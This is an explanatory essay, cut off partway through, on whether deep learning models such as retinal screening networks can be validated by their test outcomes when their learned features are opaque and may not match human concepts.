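# Can deep learning models be validated by their outcomes when people did not design their internal features?

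## What are learned features, and what does it mean to validate a model on outcomes?

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. The engineers collect many cases with known answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its answers come close to the known ones. The finished function is a model. Such models read medical scans, forecast the weather and write text, and their builders can usually measure how often they are right. Finding out which properties of a scan or a sentence an answer depended on is much harder, because no person chose those properties. Doctors, engineers and philosophers of science disagree about whether measuring how often a model is right is enough to validate it.

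Grading eye photographs is a good example because people have automated it both with and without choosing the properties themselves. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of vision loss, and most guidelines recommend a yearly check even for diabetic patients who show no sign of it. A camera photographs the retina, and a trained grader looks for lesions: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages (leaked blood) and exudates (pale fatty deposits). Patients with enough of these, or with some close to the centre of vision, then see a specialist.

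### A grader built on chosen measurements

Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *The role of haemorrhage and exudate detection in automated grading*, described a program for screening clinics in Scotland. They built a separate detector for each type of lesion and boiled the detectors' output down to five measures. L₁ is the number of microaneurysms. L₂ is the program's confidence that the upper or lower half of the retina has four or more large "blot" haemorrhages. L₃ is its confidence that there is a blot haemorrhage near the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and L₄ and L₅ are its confidence in exudates within a smaller and a larger circle around the same point. For each measure the program takes the higher value of the two eyes, and then it computes

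D = 2L₁ + 0L₂ + 0.4L₃ + 6L₄ + 5L₅

If D is above a threshold, a human grader looks at the patient's photographs.

The five multipliers are weights, which set how much each quantity counts. The team fitted them to data from 600 patients and got at least one surprising result. The weight on L₂ was zero, even though the Scottish grading rules use that sign to decide who needs an early recheck. But every quantity the weights multiply is a human concept. The doctors who graded the reference photographs even had a rule for what makes a haemorrhage a blot (it must be wider than the retinal vein at the optic disc). A doctor who doubts a result can therefore dispute it by pointing to a bright spot that the program classified as an exudate and saying that it is some other kind of deposit.

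The five measures are features. A feature is a property of the input, or a combination of properties, that a model computes and uses in its prediction. In the Scottish program, people specified the features and used the data only to determine their relative importance.

### A grader that starts from pixels

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google gave a network only 128,175 photographs and the grades doctors had assigned to them, without specifying any lesions. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times.

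The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, the intensities of its pixels. These numbers pass through a long series of stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the eye has disease worth referring. The Google network has about 22 million weights, compared with five in the Scottish formula.

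Training sets the weights. In the textbook procedure they start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Gulshan and colleagues instead started with weights from a network that had learned to classify pictures of everyday objects, which sped up training and improved the result. For each training photograph, the procedure compares the model's output with the doctors' grade and changes every weight very slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates that direction. The procedure goes through all the photographs many times, and the errors shrink.

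A learned feature is a property of the input that a network comes to compute during training without anyone having designed it. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges at particular angles, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to combinations that correspond to parts of objects. Engineers did not design these features and could not easily have done so. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Only the size of the error guides the adjustments to the weights, so if computing some property of the image helps to reduce the error, the weights drift towards computing it, whether or not any human language has a word for that property.

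The word "feature" has several meanings in that research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists some of them, including a single unit of the network, a direction in the space of a layer's possible states, and a part of a larger circuit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the word for a specific pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes, which is close to the sense used here. A pattern can be a feature in this sense even if no person could recognise it.

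Gulshan and colleagues said they did not know exactly which features the retina network had learned. They thought it likely that the network recognised haemorrhages and microaneurysms, but allowed that it might also use features "previously unknown to or ignored by humans". To lower the risk that it was relying on quirks of the equipment, they drew photographs from hundreds of clinics and many types of camera. Such a quirk would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts well in the data at hand but fails under the conditions of use.

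### Testing on cases the model has not seen

A function with 22 million adjustable numbers can fit its training photographs very closely and still do badly on new patients. Developers therefore keep some data out of training and measure the model on it, which is called a held-out test. The main held-out test for the retina network used 9,963 photographs that the team had not used in development, sampled at random from American screening sites. At the setting meant for screening, the model flagged 97.5% of the photographs with referable disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of those without (its specificity). The Scottish program had flagged 96.6% of the patients who needed attention but cleared only about half of the others. The gap in specificity is large, but the two studies used different patients and different definitions of disease, so it is not a clean measure of what learning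 from pixels added.

What a held-out test supports depends on where its cases come from. The technical term is the distribution: the pattern of cases, and of how often each occurs, from which the data come. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives the standard formulation. Call the distribution P, the model f, an input x and its correct answer y. The quantity that training tries to make small is the risk,

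R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) from P

which is the average error over all the cases that P could supply. Nobody can compute it directly. If the test cases are a random sample from P, however, the average error on the test is an estimate of it, and a low error there is a reason to expect low error on further cases from P.

The formula contains only one distribution, P. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it receives in use. Such shifts are common in retinal screening. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* concerns a grader that was developed on photographs of dilated pupils and then applied to photographs that field workers took in the community without dilation. The frequency of disease can also shift. Gulshan and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of abnormal eyes in their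 development data, so 28.1% of the photographs showed referable disease, compared with 7.8% in the American test.

They also ran a second test on 1,748 photographs from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data, and found a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9%. This was an external validation, which is a test on data from places, times, instruments or populations that supplied none of the training data. These good results are better evidence about a new hospital than the American figures are, but they come from only three hospitals and one model of camera.

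### Three things that "right" can mean

All of these tests are examples of outcome validation, which means judging a model by whether its predictions, or the results of using them, turn out right, regardless of how the model made the predictions. People use "right" for at least three measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common outcome used for validation is agreement with labels. In the American test, the correct answer for each photograph was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists. The vote cleared the great majority of the photographs, and the doctors were unanimous on 85.6% of those. They agreed much less on the photographs that counted as referable, where average agreement was 77.7% and only 19.6% of the votes were unanimous. The network's sensitivity of 97.5% is therefore a rate of agreement with a vote. Gulshan and colleagues pointed out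 that the network might do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. A test of this design could not show that, because the labels would be wrong too.

Labels also depend on how each study defines its terms. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, an Italian study from October 2026, uses a single experienced ophthalmologist's grading as the correct answer. Its definition of "referable" excludes disease of the macula, the central part of the retina, because the clinic's photographs cannot show it reliably. Gulshan and colleagues counted swelling of the macula as referable, so the same reported sensitivity for "referable" disease could cover different conditions in the two studies.

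A second measurement is agreement with later events, such as whether a patient the model flags goes on to lose sight. A weather forecast can be checked this way the next day. In eye disease the check takes years, and treatment complicates it, because a patient who is treated in time may keep her sight, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. An intermediate option is a "prognostic standard", a grading with a known relationship to clinical outcome, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* distinguishes from expert gradings whose relationship to outcome remains unsettled. Under the prognostic standard, three specialists still grade the images and vote, but they use scales with an established link to vision loss, so a positive result from the model corresponds to a known level of risk. That link comes from other patients, though, and nobody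 has to wait to see what happens to the patients whose images are being graded.

The remaining measurement is benefit, meaning whether patients do better in clinics that use the model than in clinics that do not. Even perfect agreement with labels would not guarantee this, because the patients whom the model refers may never reach a specialist, or the clinic may already have been catching them. Gulshan and colleagues called for research on whether their algorithm would improve care. The natural method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new form of screening, and *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes the design of one. That trial still relies on labels, because two experienced British graders determine who truly has referable disease, with a third to settle their disagreements.

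Philosophers use the term "Validation View" for the position that proper testing for safety and reliability is enough to justify using a model's output. Anyone who holds this view still has to say which of these measurements the testing should include.

### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

The dispute arises because deep networks are opaque. People cannot follow how a network gets from input to output, even with full access to its code and weights. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, so publishing it would remove the opacity. A deep network remains opaque even though, as Duede observes, every weight is open to inspection and the arithmetic is exact. This is because its weights have no readable meaning. A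 weight of 6 on exudates near the fovea tells a reader how much that sign counts toward the output, but one of 22 million weights in the middle of a network has no such interpretation.

Doboszewski and Elder also report the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned.

People can understand well how a model learns. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) even call the training procedure transparent. The rules are public, the code is readable, and students in a first course often have to write their own version of backpropagation. One could disagree, since no one could retrace by hand all the small corrections to 22 million weights, and in that sense the learning is opaque too. But this opacity comes from the number of steps. Anyone can work out what happened at a given step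 by looking up the rule and applying it.

Gulshan and colleagues knew their network's architecture, its training data, how its weights were adjusted and when training stopped, but they still could not name the features it had learned. Knowing the procedure does not reveal the features, because the same procedure would have produced a cat detector if the network had been trained on photographs of cats. Whatever is specific to diabetic eyes came from the photographs and their grades, and is now spread across the weights.

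This leaves two questions about any such model, which may have different answers. One is whether people may rely on its predictions. The staff of a screening clinic face this question when the model clears a patient and they must decide whether to send her home for a year. They want the prediction to be correct and may have no interest in learning anything new about the retina.

The other is whether people may draw conclusions about the world from the model. Duede discusses mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a set of geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians took this as a reason to think the properties were connected and to look for a relation they could prove. An eye researcher might hope for something similar from the retina network. If it uses a pattern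 no doctor has described, she would want to know whether the pattern is a sign of the disease or a result of the grading habits of the doctors who supplied the grades.

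## Do learned features have to match human concepts?

Google's retina network agrees closely with ophthalmologists, but it may not look for the same lesions as they do. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a common argument in machine learning that networks must have developed the same concepts as people because they can now do tasks that people use those concepts to do.

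The inference fails if other features can support the same prediction, and usually they can. Freiesleben imagines a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, which is roughly what makes something a shoe, but it could also use the texture of wool or some weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values that nobody has a name for.

Nothing in the training objective favours the features with names. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a formal version of this point for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. "How furry is this?" could be one. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

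E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

which means that f(x) tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1. In this model a feature helps to reduce the error exactly insofar as it is useful, whether or not a person could recognise it. A tail or a pair of ears, they write, is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

Training does have other biases. Many procedures penalise large weights, and some network designs make patterns among neighbouring pixels easier to learn than scattered ones. These biases could favour human concepts. Human concepts might also be the most useful features available, in which case training would arrive at them anyway. So the argument establishes only that a match is not guaranteed, and how often one occurs is an empirical question.

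### Adding with sines and cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed how a small network adds whole numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to 0 when it reaches the modulus, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock, and 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

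The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in current language models. It receives a and b as bare symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. At first it memorised these, answering them perfectly but doing poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

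By analysing the weights, the team worked out how the network gets its answers. It first turns each number into a position on a circle. For a it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and it does the same for b. It then combines the two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

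This amounts to rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b. Finally the network scores every candidate answer c by rotating back by the angle for c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when its angle is a whole number of full turns. Because 113 is prime, w(a+b−c) is a whole number of turns only if a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which happens only when c is the right answer. Subtracting 113 needs no separate step, because it changes the angle by a whole number of turns and leaves the cosine the same.

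A modulus of 7 is small enough to write out. Take 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. The scores for two frequencies, and their sum, are:

| Candidate c | 5 + 4 − c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **7** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
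| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but with k = 1 it leads the runners-up by only 0.38. The runners-up are different with k = 2, so adding the scores widens the lead to 1.6. A second frequency matters much more with a modulus of 113, because a single one would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

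Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The example shows that a network can do a familiar task with features quite unlike the ones people use for it, since few people would think of using trigonometry to add. It does not show that networks use features beyond human understanding. Sines and cosines are human concepts, which is why the team could recognise them.

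It is also a rare case in which testing can settle whether a model is correct, because there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments and compare the answers with a table, so the risk, R(f), is an exact figure instead of an estimate from a sample. Nobody could do the same with every possible photograph of a retina. Someone who ran this test without ever having heard of the circle would know as much about the network's correctness as the people who analyzed its internal workings.

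### Image patterns that people cannot see

In image recognition, the evidence for unfamiliar features came from studying networks' errors. Researchers had found that they could make a network change its label for an image by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a network labelled a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after such a change. Many researchers thought these "adversarial examples" were flaws caused by networks fitting noise in their training data. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes were altering real patterns in the images that predict the label but that people do not see.

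They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took a picture of, say, a dog, chose another class at random, such as cat, and adjusted the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat. They then added the picture to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the pictures in this set look mislabeled. They trained a new network only on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

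If the adjustments had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9% and 96.6%.

With random labels, a little visible information could still leak through, so the team ran a stricter version in which each class always received the same wrong label. For example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible features of dogs from this set would call real dogs cats in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

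These experiments are strong evidence that ordinary image collections contain predictive patterns that people do not notice, and that networks use them even when visible features are available. They do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that another researcher had built some that did not, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the invisible patterns were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in that sense. This limits how useful the patterns are, but they still predict labels on unaltered pictures, as the 2019 result showed.

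Buckner accepts that the patterns are more than noise, but not that they must be real properties of the objects. He points to artefacts, a category from signal processing that the debate had mostly ignored. A lens flare, for example, carries good information about where the light source is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light, and nobody would call it a property of the scene. Buckner also describes a German forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

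However, a pattern that people don't recognise isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Those contrasts are real and affect the birds' choice of mate. Buckner also questions why human concepts should have special authority. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought we could generally trust our sense of which things are similar because evolution had shaped it to be useful. But our ancestors never had to predict how a protein folds, so there is little reason to expect the sense of similarity we inherited from them to pick out the right features for that task.

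He proposes three ways to tell the difference. One is to work out which design choices produce which kinds of feature, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a setting in the network that made them. Another is to train networks of many designs on the same data and see whether the feature keeps appearing. The third is to intervene on the feature and see what changes. Medication can remove the migraine pattern without changing anything in the forest, whereas acting on a real feature of a protein should change how it folds.

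The difference matters less to someone who only wants correct predictions than it does to a scientist. A lens flare indicates the light source as long as the lens stays the same, but it can mislead if someone changes the lens.

### Stand-ins for concepts

If a network relies on a real regularity that no one has a word for, it is unclear what to call what it has learned. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from a modest account of concepts, in which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. For example, if a dog treats one companion sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another always as a threat, the dog plausibly has separate representations of the two animals and the two roles, and combines them as the situation requires.

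Boge doubts that current networks have concepts even in this sense. He says they develop functional concept proxies, which are internal structures that give a network abilities similar to or better than those a concept gives a person, but that fail in some circumstances where the concept would not. A network with a proxy for "dog" might sort dogs from cats more accurately than a person can, yet misclassify an image after someone alters a few pixels.

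The other half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans was responding to small unconscious movements by the people who questioned him. Machine learning researchers use the horse's name for networks that succeed on their test data through shortcuts. Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network learns from a vast, poorly understood dataset and bases its predictions on features that do generalise, but people cannot easily recognise these features and have no concept for them. The network probably could not explain them either, because it has only proxies.

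Boge's leading example of a successful network is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition against about 100 other methods, its predictions were within experimental accuracy for two thirds of the test proteins. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said some months before the competition that AlphaFold improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

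An Actually Smart Hans is a problem for science but good news for a user, because the regularity it uses is real and its predictions will continue to be right. However, the user may not be able to tell it from a Clever Hans, which can have exactly the same test score.

Boge's proxies are parts of a network that play the role of concepts. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that we are not generally entitled to assume that each part also stands for some part of the world. He compares two sorts of scientific model. In a simple linear regression, as in the Scottish screening formula, nearly every term corresponds to something in the world. At the other extreme are models like the lattice gas, which physicists have used to study how fluids flow. It consists of particles hopping between points on a grid in discrete time steps. It reproduces large-scale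 patterns of flow, but the grid does not correspond to any part of the fluid.

Duede considers deep networks similar to the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs represent things, such as a photograph and a grade, but he finds no good general reason to believe that each unit, layer or weight in between represents an individual aspect of the target. He warns people who interpret networks that an explanation that assumes such a correspondence may be quite wrong and impossible to refute.

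The parts of the modular-addition network do correspond to sines and cosines of particular numbers. That conclusion rested on several separate lines of evidence about one tiny network, so it is compatible with Duede's claim that one should not assume a correspondence in advance. Freiesleben suggests that a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The frequencies in the addition network pass this test. Freiesleben finds much weaker evidence for the popular idea that single units in larger networks store single human concepts, since such units often respond only loosely to the concept and do not play its role in the prediction.

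### Two networks that draw the same skull

If the internal parts need not correspond to anything in particular, two networks could give identical outputs and have nothing in common inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this is visible. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture, which shows the network's output for every input. The behaviour of each internal unit can be drawn as a picture too.

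One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The team then conventionally trained another network to produce exactly the same skull. The Picbreeder network was largely orderly inside, with separate units handling separate regularities of the image, but the conventionally trained one had what the team calls a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator with this defect, changing the units for hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

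Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same defect and that it harms their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and the two skulls came from very different search procedures, so it offers only limited support for a claim about language models.

A mathematical result shows more generally that networks can have the same outputs but different hidden values. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps. Such a network turns an input x into hidden values W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden values to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

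Adding two numbers, x₁ and x₂, is a simple example. Network A has the hidden values u = x₁ and v = x₂ and outputs u + v. Network B has the hidden values u = x₁ + 100x₂ and v = x₁ − 100x₂ and outputs 0.505u + 0.495v, which simplifies to x₁ + x₂. Both networks always output the correct sum, but only A's hidden values are the numbers being added.

Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of such solutions and found that the hidden values could be almost anything. For example, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden values, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still did its task perfectly. Networks with the same hidden values can also compute different functions.

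They found that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden values to reflect the task, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. Networks A and B show why. If the first output weight in A drifts from 1 to 1.01, the output becomes 1.01x₁ + x₂, which is almost the same as before. If the first output weight in B drifts by the same amount, from 0.505 to 0.515, the output becomes 1.01x₁ + 2x₂, which doubles the contribution of the second number. The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations with non-linear ones showed the same pattern.

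If two models give the same output for every possible input, they predict equally well, however different they are inside. Their internal differences matter when somebody retrains a model on new data, edits its weights, rounds them to save memory, or tries to explain how it works. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes Kumar's two networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

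Kumar and colleagues' worry about generalisation applies to models whose training data leave gaps. Two models that agree only on the test data may well disagree in those gaps, and then their internals can matter a great deal for prediction. The worry cannot apply to the two skull networks, because there are no unseen pixels on which they could differ.

### How far networks converge

In practice, networks often learn similar features, and sometimes recognisably human ones. Freiesleben notes that the early layers of trained image networks closely resemble edge detectors that engineers once designed by hand. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain why the sines and cosines "reliably emerge" from random starting weights. Networks trained on modular addition still differ in some ways, however. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular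 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found that different training settings produce different mechanisms. It had also found that a simpler type of network uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or about 56 for a modulus of 113, while transformers use far fewer.

Some apparent differences between networks come from the way researchers compare them. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 artificial features from different random starts. Each network had 32 units and represented nearly all the features, with several to a unit, but the two networks in a pair grouped them differently. Comparing the networks unit by unit therefore made them look dissimilar. After another program separated the features, the similarity score was close to its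 maximum of 1. Separating the features also increased the measured similarity between larger image networks, and between image networks and scans of human brains.

The boldest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model was trained only on images and another only on text. The usual test uses about a thousand captioned images. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. Researchers then check whether images with similar lists also have captions with similar lists. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models.

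Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that some of this increase came from how similarity was measured. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and taking the best match among more pairs of layers gives a higher score by chance. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, measured the remaining similarity, and used it as the zero point.

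Across 204 pairs of models, the correction weakened the evidence for overall convergence. The correlation between the language model's capability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But when similarity was measured only by whether the two models agreed about each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

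Later tests have disputed how to read these figures:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links and found that more capable models increasingly chose the same links, although they agreed much less on how long the links were.
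- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of those shared links merely join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also show that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a real trend, and conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.
- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found, as Shi and colleagues report, that agreement about neighbours collapses on larger collections of images unless one counts more neighbours, and inferred that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together, which makes the test stricter.

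*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The best-supported claim is that models agree on which inputs are neighbours, but two models can both place a photograph of a beagle near one of a terrier while using different properties of the images. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality from this agreement, some of which may come from spurious correlations.

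Even when networks learn the same features as each other, those features may not match human concepts. A change that makes one image network mislabel a picture often fools other networks too, even ones with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues propose that this happens because the networks have learned the same invisible patterns. To test this, they trained five types of network on their strange-looking pictures with the fixed wrong labels. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the types most often fooled by changes made for the original network. Here the networks had converged on features that people cannot see. Freiesleben interprets the evidence as a whole to mean that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

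## What is the case for judging a model by its results alone?

Defenders of the Validation View would judge Google's retina network on test results alone, such as its published rate of agreement with ophthalmologists, even though nobody can list the features it uses. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states that a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output in her decisions if the device has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

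According to the rival Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if someone offers her a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the device produced it. A separate method produces this explanation after the device gives its output. One example is a coloured map of the parts of a scan that most affected the output.

So testing is enough on the Validation View, while the Explanation View requires an explanation and can require thorough testing too. The two views disagree about devices that have passed their tests but come with no explanation.

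The plausibility of the Validation View depends on the tests used. Holm quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who ask for "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many populations as possible, with evidence that patients' health improves and that no marginalised group suffers disproportionately. Testing whether a model's outputs match the labels in held-out data falls far short of this standard.

### Aspirin, lithium and experts

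The best-known argument for the Validation View is that medicine already accepts treatments on good evidence of benefit, so it seems inconsistent to require more of a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report these examples from the philosopher Alex John London, whose conclusions they reject. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, add citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why.

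The same goes for human experts. People are often wrong about what led them to a judgement, and they are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A doctor who explains a diagnosis to a patient may therefore give plausible reasons that had little to do with how the doctor reached it.

Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed this easy-to-understand theory was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy.

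Critics reply that a model is not like a drug. Pierce and colleagues quote Véliz and co-authors, who point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Véliz and co-authors add that how aspirin works is a natural fact, but how an algorithm works "depends on us".

The point about change is correct, but it does not apply to every model. A developer can freeze the weights after training, and a regulator can require new tests whenever the developer alters them. The point about dependence on people is harder to answer. Nobody can redesign aspirin to make it easier to understand, but developers choose how to build a model and could often have chosen a more transparent design. This is a good reason to ask developers to try a transparent design, but it doesn't show that a doctor should refuse an opaque model that has passed its tests when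 no transparent one does as well.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, see another difference between drugs and networks. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell a patient who took part in the trials and what the researchers measured. A network may instead base its output on some mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to the doctor or the patient. This is again the problem of non-human features. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets how the drug was tested against how the network works inside. Developers can also publish who was in a network's training and test data, and a doctor can check whether her patient resembles them.

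Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, think drugs are the wrong comparison. They note that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because users must understand how it can fail to control those failures. They also doubt that medicine should be content with unexplained drugs.

The analogy still shows that not knowing how a treatment or device works is not a sufficient reason to reject it. But opaque models don't yet warrant the same acceptance as aspirin on the strength of this analogy, because a drug has to make patients better, and the 2016 results for the retina network showed only that its output agreed with the judgments of a panel of doctors.

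### Reliability without looking inside

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a more general theory, computational reliabilism, that also applies outside medicine. He distinguishes between justifying an output from inside the algorithm, by showing how it got from input to output, and justifying it from outside, as his theory does. He compares algorithms to microscopes. A biologist trusts a microscope because of the optics used to build and calibrate it, her own training, and a community of scientists who can accept or reject what she reports.

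By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. For an algorithm to be reliable, people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what he calls reliability indicators. "Most of the time" includes cases that have not come up yet, so a good record is evidence of reliability but is not the same thing.

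Durán describes three types of indicator:

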